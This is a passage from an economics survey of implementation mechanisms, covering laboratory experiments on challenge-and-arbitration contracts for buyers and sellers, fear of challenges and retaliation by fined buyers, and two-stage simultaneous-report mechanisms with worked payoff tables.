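The traders also pay much less in fines while learning under the new mechanism. In the last version, they never stop making payments, because the lotteries still determine the outcome with a small probability.

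The result is encouraging, but the test is easy. The price should be 10 in three of the four states, so in the simulated state only one false report leads to the wrong price. The regret formula is also weaker than the theory requires. It compares a message with everything the player did in the past, whereas a correlated equilibrium requires a separate comparison for each message the player used. In general, the simpler comparison guarantees only a looser kind of equilibrium, which the theorem does not cover. Finally, the simulated players have 200 rounds to learn what to say, with the same value and cost each time. A buyer and seller who trade once have no such chance to learn, and in repeated trade the value and cost may change.

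### What the designer must know and control

Transferable money is the most restrictive assumption. In the basic mechanism, all participants must be able to pay more than they could gain from a different outcome, and must value money the same whatever the outcome. These conditions may be reasonable for two firms, but a club electing a president can hardly fine members for disagreeing about one another's preferences. The mechanism of Chatterji and colleagues is an alternative where payments are impossible.

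The designer must also know the possible types, including how strongly each type prefers one outcome to another. Suppose that in the example b is worth only 2.1 to a Bob of type 2, not the 3 the designer assumed. If he and Alice are both reporting state 1, switching to an honest first report now gives him about 1.85, because the small chance of a dictator lottery lowers his expected payoff by more than getting b raises it. Continuing to lie gives him 2. Both reporting state 1 throughout is then an equilibrium, and its outcome is a, the wrong one. A smaller ε would fix this, but the designer has to know how small to make it.

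A designer sometimes needs to know less when participants can present evidence. *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (2022) requires the same finite mechanism to work for all payoffs below a known bound. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, can identify the state only from preferences, so they must tailor the challenges to the list of types.

Even when the designer has the right list, participants may not understand the rules. A message in the two-state example consists of only one or two short answers, but to see why he should be honest, Bob has to work out a lottery over which report the designer will check, another lottery over outcomes, and fines that depend on what Alice says. His incentive to be honest can also be small. When he reports state 1 and Alice reports state 2, being honest about his type raises his expected payoff only from −3.30 to −3.25. *Price & Choose* (2022) observes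 that Nash equilibrium often predicts behaviour poorly in experiments with simultaneous moves and lotteries, and proposes that one person set prices and the other choose an option.

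## Laboratory tests of challenge and arbitration stages

Moore and Repullo's challenge mechanism is less demanding for participants than a finite mechanism with two reports and several lotteries, because people move one at a time and the first mover only has to predict two later moves. Two teams of economists, both including Ernst Fehr and Tom Wilkening, tested it on students playing buyers and sellers. Many participants lied in both experiments, but for different reasons in each.

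### A trading game with small fines

In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2018), Aghion, Fehr and colleagues used a good worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, with equal probability. Under the rule, the buyer always buys the good at half its value.

1. The buyer announces 70 or 20.
2. The seller either lets him have the good for half of what he announced, which ends play, or challenges.
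3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 25 and may buy the good for 5 more than the value he announced. If he does, the seller receives the price and the fine. If he refuses, nobody gets the good and the seller pays 25 too.

The table lists the buyer's payoff first.

| Course of play | Good is worth 70 | Good is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| "70", no challenge | 35, 35 | −15, 35 |
| "70", challenge, buyer accepts | −30, 100 | −80, 100 |
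| "20", no challenge | 60, 10 | 10, 10 |
| "20", challenge, buyer accepts | 20, 50 | −30, 50 |
| Any challenge, buyer refuses | −25, −25 | −25, −25 |

As in the earlier buyer-seller contract, telling the truth is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium when both people know the value. A high announcement ended play in that contract, but here the seller can also challenge a high announcement, which made a large difference.

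The main sessions involved 348 students at the University of Melbourne. Each student kept the same role for 20 periods, ten with exact information about the good and ten with slightly noisy information. Half the sessions began with the noisy periods. Nobody met the same partner twice within a set of ten. The instructions listed every payoff, and the students answered practice questions before they started. Their earnings averaged about 51 Australian dollars for an hour and a half.

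The experimenters conveyed the good's value by drawing balls from a container. With exact information, the container held 20 red balls if the good was worth 70 and 20 blue balls if it was worth 20. The seller and the buyer each got their own draw. Before seeing his ball, the buyer chose an announcement for each colour, so the experimenters could observe in every period what he would announce for a valuable good.

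With exact information, the later stages worked almost as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93.4% of lies and fewer than 5% of truthful announcements, and after a lie, buyers accepted more than 90% of the counter-offers. Yet when the good was worth 70, buyers lied by announcing 20 in 30.8% of cases, and this rate fell only to about 25% in the last four periods. Over the last five periods, 61% of the students acting as buyers never lied and 17% always did.

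Given how often sellers actually challenged, a buyer with a good worth 70 earned about 32.5 on average by telling the truth and about 22.6 by lying.

### What the buyers feared

After choosing their announcements, buyers said how likely the seller was to challenge each one: never, unlikely, likely or always. Compared with buyers who answered "never" for a truthful "70", those who answered "likely" were 40 percentage points more likely to lie, and those who answered "always" were 59 points more likely. Controlling for differences between individuals and periods reduces these gaps to 19 and 23 points. Buyers' beliefs account for about a fifth of the variation in lying.

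The researchers did not pay for accuracy in these sessions, so they ran others with 90 new students and paid for it. Each buyer estimated the percentage chance of a challenge, and the computer drew a number from 0 to 100. If the estimate was no higher than the draw, the buyer could win $20 if the seller did not challenge. If it was higher, he faced the computer instead, which challenged with the probability it had drawn. Exaggerating the chance of a challenge can therefore reduce a buyer's chance of winning. If he believes it is 30% but says 60%, and the computer draws 50, he faces a 50% risk instead of the 30% he expected from the seller.

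The first two rows below give the results for a good worth 70, and the last two give the buyer's average payoff implied by those results.

| | Buyers' average estimate | What sellers did |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge to a truthful "70" | 30.4% | 9.1% |
| Challenge to a false "20" | 58.7% | 85.0% |
| Payoff from the truth | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| Payoff from lying | 36.5 | 26.0 |

Buyers overestimated the risk of telling the truth and underestimated the risk of lying. By their own estimates, lying was more profitable in 79% of the cases in which they lied, but also in 73% of the cases in which they told the truth. Much of the honesty in this experiment therefore seems to come from a dislike of lying rather than from the fines. The figures may exaggerate this somewhat, because the correct estimates are near 0% and 100%, so careless answers would mostly err in the directions observed.

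People may also decide to lie first and then report beliefs that justify it. The best evidence against this comes from four more sessions, with 82 students, in which sellers could not challenge an announcement of 70. With exact information, lying fell by 15.6 percentage points, or about half the rate in the main sessions. When the periods with exact information came second, after buyers had some practice, only 7.1% of announcements for valuable goods were lies. Fear of an unjustified challenge therefore explains roughly half of the lying and perhaps more, although the altered game is also simpler to understand.

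Experience does little to correct the fear, because a buyer who always lies never finds out how sellers respond to the truth. Lying is also safe, since it earns him at least 20 as long as he accepts the counter-offer. In the sessions with paid estimates, about a quarter of the buyers lied in at least nine periods out of ten, and they told nearly two-thirds of all the lies. Aghion and colleagues point out that this pattern is a self-confirming equilibrium. The buyer correctly predicts everything he observes and is wrong only about how sellers would respond if he told the truth.

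### A few balls of the wrong colour

To add noise, the experimenters replaced one or two of the 20 balls in each container with balls of the other colour, which made each signal wrong 5% or 10% of the time. The perturbation theorem shows that some kinds of small doubt create unwanted equilibria, but it does not establish whether people would play them.

| | Exact | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
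| Buyers with a high signal who announced 20 | 30.8% | 45.9% | 52.2% |
| Sellers with a high signal who challenged "20" | 93.4% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Sellers with a low signal who challenged "20" | 4.8% | 20.7% | 18.8% |
| Buyers with a low signal who announced 20 and accepted after a challenge | 2.4% | 27.7% | 30.2% |

The changes in the last two rows occur because complete honesty cannot be an equilibrium. Suppose everyone is honest, and a buyer with a low signal announces 20. If the seller challenges, the buyer infers that her signal was high. The two signals are equally reliable and cancel out, so he now values the good at 45 on average and accepts the offer to buy it for 25. A seller with a low signal would therefore also gain by challenging.

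The rise in lying is harder to explain. In one unwanted equilibrium of this game, buyers always announce 20 and sellers never challenge, but these sellers still challenged more than 85% of the lies. Given how often sellers challenged, lying was still unprofitable for buyers. Aghion and colleagues also calculate a mixed equilibrium for selfish players, in which buyers with a high signal never lie. They can account for extra lies in equilibrium only by assuming that some buyers will give up money to punish a seller who challenges them.

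The buyers' expectations did change. The share who thought sellers would always challenge a lie fell from 42% to 25%, and the share who thought they would never challenge the truth fell from 48% to 36%. Fear of unjustified challenges does not fully explain the lying, because in the sessions where sellers could not challenge "70", buyers with a high signal still lied 27% of the time in the later periods when there was 10% noise.

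Another 82 students played with signals that were wrong only 1% of the time. They lied about as often as those with 5% noise, though sellers with low signals made only half as many challenges. Noise too small to matter much for anyone's estimate of the good's value still made players trust one another less. The theorem's practical warning therefore holds up well in this game, even if people did not play the equilibrium behind it.

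### Large fines and small lies

In 2002, Maskin asked why existing institutions do not perform as well as subgame-perfect mechanisms. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014) took up the question in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, an experiment on the hold-up problem. The guns in the title stand for large fines, which keep the peace only as long as nobody uses them.

The design and most of the results are in Fehr, Powell and Wilkening's *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021). The seller first chooses low or high effort. Low effort costs her 30 and produces a good worth 120 to the buyer, while high effort costs 120 and produces one worth 260. The joint gain is 90 with low effort and 140 with high effort. Both people know the good's value, and the buyer announces a value from 100 to 300 in steps of 20. The price is 70 for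 an announcement of 100 and rises by 15 with each step, so an honest buyer pays 190 for a good worth 260 and each side gains 70. If the seller could not challenge, the buyer would always announce 100, and the price of 70 would not cover the cost of high effort.

Challenges follow the same rules as in the first experiment, except that the fines are 250 instead of 25. With selfish players, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is high effort and an honest announcement.

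In the first ten periods, sellers chose high effort in only 57% of 460 trades. After high effort, 54% of buyers told a small lie by announcing between 200 and 240, and sellers challenged only 26% of these lies. When a seller challenged one, the buyer refused the counter-offer 94% of the time.

These refusals caused both people large losses. After high effort, a challenge and a refusal, a buyer and seller lose 620 between them, whereas they could have had 90 without arbitration. Arbitration can add at most 50 to a trade, so one refusal cancels the gain from about 14 successful trades. On average, pairs earned less than the 90 they could have been sure of. In the next ten periods, either person could opt out of arbitration beforehand. Buyers did so 58% of the time and sellers 16%.

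### Why a fined buyer hits back

Suppose the good is worth 260, the buyer announces 240 and the seller challenges. The buyer has lost the 250 whatever he does next, and the seller has already paid for her effort. Their remaining payoffs are:

| | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer accepts at 245 | 260 − 245 − 250 = −235 | 245 + 250 = 495 |
| Buyer refuses | −250 | −250 |

By refusing, the buyer gives up 15 and takes 745 away from the seller. An angry person may find that a bargain.

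The reciprocity model makes this precise. Each person maximises their own payoff minus ψλ times the other person's payoff. The number ψ is the most that the person would ever pay to reduce the other's payoff by 1. The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how aggrieved they are, meaning how far they think the other person is knowingly pushing them below the payoff that the pricing rule promised. For a buyer who has just paid the fine, λ is 1. He refuses if

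−250 + 250ψ > −235 − 495ψ,

which holds if ψ is greater than 15/745, or about 0.02. He only has to be willing to pay two cents to cost the seller a dollar.

The seller is in a much weaker position, because she can still avoid her own fine. If she lets the lie pass, she gets a price of 175 and the buyer gains 85. If she challenges and he refuses, both get −250. She would then give up 425 to reduce his payoff by 335, which makes sense only if ψ is above 1.27. Aghion and colleagues report estimates from this experiment that put people's willingness to pay between 0.17 and 0.46. People in this range would retaliate as buyers but would not challenge as sellers, and a buyer who knows this can safely tell a small lie.

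The same calculation explains why the lies were small. If the buyer announces 100 instead, the counter-offer is 105, and refusing it costs him 155 and the seller 605. He must then be willing to give up 26 cents for each dollar the seller loses, so the seller can challenge with more confidence.

If everyone's ψ were common knowledge, sellers with ordinary preferences would never challenge a small lie that they expected the buyer to defend. Some did, probably because they could not tell which buyers would retaliate. Fehr and colleagues also prove that any mechanism of this form in which the price varies with the value fails for some combination of a vindictive buyer and a mild seller.

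### Telling fear and retaliation apart

The two experiments used nearly the same rules but produced opposite behaviour after a lie.

| | Aghion and colleagues, exact information | Fehr and colleagues, main treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 25 | 250 |
| Lies about a valuable good | 31% | 54% (small lies) |
| Lies that sellers challenged | 93% | 26% |
| Justified challenges that buyers refused | Under 10% | 94% |
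| What the buyer gives up to take 1 from the seller | 0.60 | 0.02 (smallest lie) |

Aghion's team deliberately created the difference in the last row by choosing payoffs that made revenge expensive. Retaliation cannot explain the lies in their experiment, because the buyers who lied nearly always accepted the counter-offer. In the experiment with large fines, the refusals cannot be due to mistaken beliefs, because the buyer moves last and has nothing to predict, and accepting always leaves him with more money. The beliefs behind the earlier moves were also fairly accurate. Most buyers thought a challenge to an announcement of 240 was unlikely, and most sellers who faced a small lie expected the buyer to refuse if they challenged.

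The games differ in other ways too, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Evidence from within the experiment with large fines is better. The students filled in a questionnaire two weeks beforehand about how readily they take revenge. After high effort, buyers who scored above the median were 28.5 percentage points more likely than other buyers to tell a small lie, even after controlling for differences in their beliefs about challenges.

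Further treatments changed one thing at a time. One cut every price by 20, which gave buyers more to lose from a challenge. Small lies after high effort fell to 16%, but 38% of the buyers now announced more than the good was worth, apparently because they feared that the seller would challenge the truth. The next treatment barred the seller from challenging a truthful announcement. (No real contract could include this rule, because a court would have to know the good's value.) The exaggerated announcements disappeared after high effort, but buyers still refused 87% of the justified challenges to small lies, compared with 79% before, so removing the fear had no visible effect on retaliation.

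Lowering the fine from 250 to 80 did not solve the problem either. Refusing a challenge to the smallest lie still cost the buyer only 15 but cost the seller 405. Of the buyers with a good worth 260, 41% announced the minimum of 100. They expected the seller to challenge and were content to accept, which guaranteed them 75. Telling the truth would have earned them 90, or −80 if the seller challenged and they refused.

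Some of the refusals may have been mistakes. But people who make random errors and still choose the better option more often than the worse one would refuse at most half the time, well short of 94%. Fehr and colleagues also gave 80 students intensive training, including six periods against a computer that always made the most profitable move. They conclude that the training did not reduce retaliation, but their counts look more favourable to me. After high effort, trained buyers refused 23 of 42 challenges to small lies, or 55%. Better understanding seems to help quite a lot, but a good deal of spite remains. The average pair still earned only 54.5.

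### A fine for the seller too

The 2014 paper argued that these mechanisms were unlikely to work unless someone could make them robust to retaliation. By 2021, the researchers had found a version that worked much better and that relies on sellers' desire to retaliate.

1. The buyer and the seller announce a value at the same time. If they agree, they trade at the corresponding price.
2. If they disagree, the seller pays a fine at once. She then either accepts the buyer's announcement or challenges it.
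3. After a challenge, the buyer pays his fine and receives the counter-offer, as before. If he accepts, the seller receives the price and his fine. If he refuses, there is no trade, but she pays nothing more.

The seller's fine no longer deters her from challenging, because she has already paid it. Suppose the fines are still 250 and the buyer announces 240 for a good worth 260. A challenge that the buyer refuses now costs her only the price of 175 that she would otherwise have received, instead of 425 under the original rules. She is willing to challenge out of anger alone if ψ is above 0.52, down from 1.27. A seller who cares only about money would challenge if she thought the buyer had at least a 35% chance of accepting, down from 57%.

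In the first ten periods, sellers chose high effort in 278 of 400 trades, and about three-quarters of each side's subsequent reports were true. In 53 disagreements, the buyer had understated the value. Sellers challenged in 50 of them, and buyers refused only 13 times. In the second phase, sellers chose high effort in 366 of 400 trades, and more than 90% of each side's subsequent reports were true. *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) describes both truth-telling and efficiency as high.

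This is a large improvement, but participants incurred many fines while learning the new rules. In the first ten periods, 184 trades led to a disagreement, and 76 ended with two fines and no sale. The 50 challenges are also not directly comparable with the 26% under the original rules, because a seller who expects a lie can now avoid a dispute by announcing the same false value. The model also does not fully explain why buyers became so much more willing to accept, since refusing after the smallest lie still costs a buyer only about three cents for every dollar he takes from the seller.

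Fehr and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium for a wider range of preferences under the redesign than under the original rules. But they also give an example in which both people announce 240 for a good worth 260 and neither gains by deviating, although the original mechanism would have had only truthful equilibria. The redesign therefore makes partial implementation easier, but full implementation can fail.

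### From student traders to real contracts

Maskin suggested to Aghion's team that people who write their own contract would discuss how they expect to use it. The students in the experiment had no chance to do this. Such a discussion might well calm a buyer who fears an unjustified challenge, but it is less clear that it would discourage revenge.

The stakes were also modest. If every payoff were multiplied by 10,000, retaliation would still cost two cents on the dollar, but the buyer would have to give up 150,000 to punish the seller. A firm with shareholders might accept the counter-offer, however annoyed its managers were. Unlike students who meet once, real traders also have reputations to protect, which could make them either more forgiving or more determined to punish.

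Both experiments involved two people and a rule that assigns one price to each value. Failure under these conditions is evidence against more complicated mechanisms of the same type. Success would not show that a mechanism can implement a correspondence, because the students never had to settle on one of several acceptable prices.

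## The simultaneous-report mechanism and its tests

In both experiments, one person had to respond to something the other had already announced. Sellers had to decide whether to provoke a buyer who had just lied to them, and honest buyers worried about how sellers would react to the truth. In *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) developed a class of two-stage mechanisms that they call simultaneous-report mechanisms. Richard Holden and Tom Wilkening worked on both this paper and the experiment by Aghion, Fehr and colleagues.

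The theorem is that these mechanisms fully implement any social choice function that responds only to preferences, provided the participants know the state. No mechanism can implement functions that respond to anything more. The theorem also covers functions that are not monotonic, such as a price that follows the buyer's value.

Simultaneous reporting does not by itself make people honest. In *Truth by Consensus*, Camera, Garratt and Monnet (2024) ran an experiment in which participants routinely misreported an event they all knew about when they could profit from it. The paper also shows theoretically that consensus can't guarantee the truth even if some people have to be honest. The second stage therefore has to give someone an incentive to contradict a shared lie.

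### A contract with two stages

The contract below illustrates the idea and is not the one used in Chen, Holden and colleagues' experiments. It follows the outline of the two-person mechanism with money that Maskin and Sjostrom present. The good, taken from Aghion and colleagues' experiment, is worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, who should pay half its value.

1. The buyer and the seller each report 70 or 20 without seeing the other's report. If the reports match, the buyer gets the good for half the reported value.
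2. If the reports differ, the buyer pays a third party a fine of 40 and may then buy the good for 45.
   - If he buys, the seller receives the 45, but she pays a fine of 40 if she reported 20.
   - If he refuses, nobody gets the good. The third party passes the buyer's fine on to the seller if she reported 20, and she gets nothing if she reported 70.

The table gives the buyer's payoff first and assumes that he makes the more profitable choice at the second stage.

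| First reports | Good is worth 70 | Good is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both report 70 | 35, 35 | −15, 35 |
| Buyer 70, seller 20 | −15, 5 | −40, 40 |
| Buyer 20, seller 70 | −15, 45 | −40, 0 |
| Both report 20 | 60, 10 | 10, 10 |

Suppose the good is worth 70. If the reports disagree, the buyer will buy, since he gains 25 by doing so. The seller therefore does better by reporting honestly, whatever the buyer reports. She gets 35 instead of 5 if he is honest, and 45 instead of 10 if he lies. The buyer can work this out, so he expects 35 from the truth and −15 from a lie. The lie would earn him 60 if the seller also lied, but she would get 35 less than by being honest.

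If the good is worth 20, the buyer will refuse it after a disagreement. The seller again does better by telling the truth. She gets 40 rather than 35 if the buyer exaggerates, and 10 rather than 0 if he doesn't. The fine has to be more than 35 because the seller receives it for contradicting an exaggerating buyer, to whom she could otherwise have sold the good for 35.

Each comparison is strict, so nobody has a reason to mix a lie into a random choice either.

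### What people may believe after a surprise

The older three-stage mechanism has the same three steps (the buyer's last choice, the seller's response, the buyer's report). The order matters because it determines what the seller has seen when she decides.

Subgame perfection assumes that people go on expecting sensible behaviour from one another after a move that no sensible person would have made. Chen, Holden and colleagues use initial rationalizability, which drops this assumption. To find the initially rationalizable strategies, delete strategies in rounds:

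- In the first round, keep a strategy only if there are some beliefs under which it is the best plan at every point where the person might have to move.
- In each later round, the beliefs a person holds at the outset may give weight only to strategies that the others still have left.
- If something happens that a person had thought impossible, they may then believe anything about the others' strategies, including the deleted ones.

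Full implementation requires every combination of surviving strategies to lead to the right outcome. More strategies survive under the weaker assumption, which makes the designer's task harder.

The three-stage mechanism in Aghion and colleagues' experiment fails this test. Suppose the good is worth 70 and the seller is sure the buyer will say so, but the buyer announces 20. She had thought this impossible, so she may conclude that he is confused and would turn down a profitable counter-offer. She would then lose 25 by challenging and earn 10 by letting the lie pass, so she doesn't challenge. A buyer who expects her to reason like this announces 20 and makes 60 instead of 35. Further rounds don't remove either strategy.

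In the two-stage contract, the seller reports before she has seen the buyer do anything, so nothing has yet given her reason to doubt that he will choose sensibly. She needs no other belief about him. The buyer may be surprised when the reports differ, but he moves last and knows what the good is worth to him, so his beliefs about the seller don't affect his choice.

Chen, Holden and colleagues also describe their mechanisms as robust to a wide variety of reasoning processes and behavioural assumptions. In their illustrative contract, the seller does not need much confidence about the buyer's later choices to report honestly. When the good is worth 70 and she expects the buyer to report 20, she does better by reporting honestly if she thinks there is at least a 23% chance that he will buy at the second stage. Her hardest case is a buyer who exaggerates the value of a good worth 20. She must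 then be about 86% sure that he will refuse to pay 45 for it.

The buyer needs more confidence in the seller. With a good worth 70, he should tell the truth only if he thinks she is more than 60% likely to do the same. A larger fine lowers this threshold, but never to 50%, so a buyer who thinks the seller is equally likely to lie or tell the truth will always prefer to lie. An honest buyer also pays the fine when the seller misreports. Fear of the other person's mistakes, which caused much of the lying in the earlier experiment, can therefore still lead buyers to lie here.

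### Small doubts about the value

Chen, Holden and colleagues prove that their mechanisms are robust to small amounts of incomplete information about the state. This appears to conflict with the earlier perturbation theorem, which shows that any finite stage mechanism for a non-monotonic rule has unwanted equilibria under some small doubts. Both results can hold only if the newer one covers fewer kinds of doubt or uses a lower standard for success.

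In the illustrative contract, the crucial question is whether the buyer knows his own value. Suppose he does, while the seller has a signal that is wrong 5% of the time. He still makes the right choice at the second stage. The case that tempts the seller most is a low signal combined with a buyer who always reports the opposite of the truth. If the good really is worth 20, honesty gains her 5, and if it is worth 70, honesty costs her 35. On average she still gains

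0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 35 = 3

by reporting her signal. The buyer then expects 32.5 from reporting a value of 70 honestly and −11.25 from lying. Both are honest, but one trade in 20 still ends in a disagreement because the seller's signal was wrong. These disagreements cost the pair an average of 3.5 per trade, out of an average joint gain of 45. The loss disappears as the signal becomes exact.

Now suppose the buyer has only a signal too, and conflicting signals nearly always mean that the good is worth 20. As in the older buyer-seller contract, both people reporting 20 whatever their signals is then an equilibrium, and simultaneous reports alone don't rule it out. It exists because an unexpected report of 70 from the seller can make the buyer doubt his own high signal and refuse the good.

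When participants lack complete information, the weak assumption about reasoning also limits what stages can add. Battigalli and Catonini (2024), in *Monotonicity and Robust Implementation under Forward Induction Reasoning*, review results for designers who want a mechanism to work whatever participants initially believe about one another's types. Stages allow approximate implementation of additional rules if participants interpret past moves as rational wherever they can, because they can then infer something about one another's types from those moves. If participants believe in one another's rationality only at the outset, stages bring no such gain. The simultaneous-report theorem avoids this limit because its participants already know the state.

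### In the laboratory

Chen, Holden and colleagues tested one of their mechanisms on human subjects. It did well at getting people to tell the truth, whether or not they had complete information. It also outperformed various earlier mechanisms on truth-telling and efficiency.

A mechanism with mostly honest reports can still waste a lot of money if the remaining disagreements are expensive, as Fehr and colleagues' subjects found. In the illustrative contract, suppose the good is worth 70 and the buyer reports honestly but the seller reports 20. Together they lose 10, when they could have shared 70. A mechanism that produces mostly honest reports and wastes little money is a much better candidate for an actual contract.

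They also tested the mechanism on a two-sided hold-up problem, in which both parties can invest before they trade. For example, suppose a good is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the seller 5 to make. The seller can spend 3 to raise the value to 14, and the buyer can spend 2 to lower the seller's cost to 1. At a fixed price of 8, neither would invest, because each would pay for a benefit that goes entirely to the other. The following prices solve the problem by giving each party the whole benefit of its own investment.

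| Who invests | Price | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Seller only | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| Buyer only | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Each party now gains by investing, whatever the other does. But a court can't enforce these prices directly, so the contract has to get the parties to reveal both the value and the cost. The test of the value works as before. The test of the cost reverses the roles, so after a disagreement the seller could be asked whether she would make the good for 3. She would accept if her cost were 1 and refuse if it were 5. Chen, Holden and colleagues found that their mechanism can induce efficient investment by both sides. Inducing investment is harder than getting people to report a value that a computer has assigned to them, because they must trust the reporting stage enough to spend money before they reach it.

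The subjects were also willing to use the mechanism when they had a choice. This is encouraging because people who write their own contracts will not sign one that frightens them, even if it would make them report honestly. In the experiment by Fehr and colleagues with large fines, by contrast, buyers often opted out of arbitration.

Better results than other mechanisms do not show which feature caused the improvement, because mechanisms can differ in the order of moves, the size of the fines and the difficulty of the reasoning all at once. Fehr and colleagues' redesigned mechanism also has both people report simultaneously, and it too produced high rates of honesty. This fits the theory that deciding before hearing a provocative announcement helps. But the redesign also made the seller pay her fine before deciding whether to challenge, so it does not isolate the effect of simultaneous reports.

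### Revenge and renegotiation

A buyer who loses 40 because the seller contradicted him may want to retaliate by refusing the good. In the illustrative contract, a buyer caught understating a good worth 70 would lose 25 by refusing it, and the seller would lose 45, so he would pay 56 cents for each dollar the seller loses. Estimates from the experiment with large fines suggested that people would pay only 17 to 46 cents, so he would probably buy.

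This protection depends on the payments. Suppose, as might seem natural, the contract gave the seller the buyer's fine after a purchase and fined her 40 after a refusal that contradicted her report. The buyer's refusal would then cost her 125, and revenge would cost the buyer only 20 cents for each dollar she lost. Neither payment is needed to make her honest in this example. A designer who adds larger rewards and penalties for safety can make the mechanism work less well.

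The parties might also bargain after a refusal. If they split the gain equally, a buyer with a good worth 70 can refuse to pay 45 and then get it for 35. He would refuse whatever the good was worth, so his choice would reveal nothing about its value. Lowering the second-stage price from 45 to 22 restores the test. A buyer with a good worth 70 then gains 48 by buying at once and 35 by waiting, while a buyer with a good worth 20 loses 2 by buying at once and gains 10 by waiting. The seller now needs a small fine when a refusal contradicts her report of 70, because otherwise she could exaggerate the value of a good worth 20 and still sell it for 10 after the refusal. The contract still depends on a third party who keeps the fines and does not collude with either side.

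### If several prices were acceptable

The theorem covers social choice functions. To see what a correspondence would require, suppose that prices of 35 and 45 are both acceptable when the good is worth 70, while 10 remains the only acceptable price when it is worth 20. Each person would have to name a price as well as a value. If any difference between the messages led to the second stage, two honest people could pay fines because they named different acceptable prices. The second stage should therefore depend only on the reported values, and the contract needs a separate rule for setting the price.

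Three rules are possible here, if the fine rises to 50 so that a price of 45 does not tempt the seller to lie:

- **The seller chooses.** She always names 45, so 35 never occurs and the contract achieves only weak implementation.
- **A coin toss decides.** Both prices occur, which satisfies Mezzetti and Renou's definition, but the parties cannot settle on either one.
- **The price is 45 if both name it, and 35 otherwise.** Both prices are possible under initial rationalizability. But the buyer would name 45 only if he were certain that the seller was going to name 35, in which case his own choice would make no difference. He pays 45 only if he is wrong.

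The third rule meets the formal standard, though few sellers would rely on getting a price of 45. A rule that makes both prices stable equilibria could instead penalise people for naming different prices. Under initial rationalizability, however, people may fail to coordinate, so the outcome when they name different prices must also be acceptable.

Price-and-choose, in which one person sets prices for the options and the other picks one, avoids this problem in some cases. Ogaku points out that it can implement a correspondence for sharing risk without asking people to name acceptable allocations simultaneously, so they cannot fail to coordinate at that step. But the person who sets the prices must predict what the other will choose.
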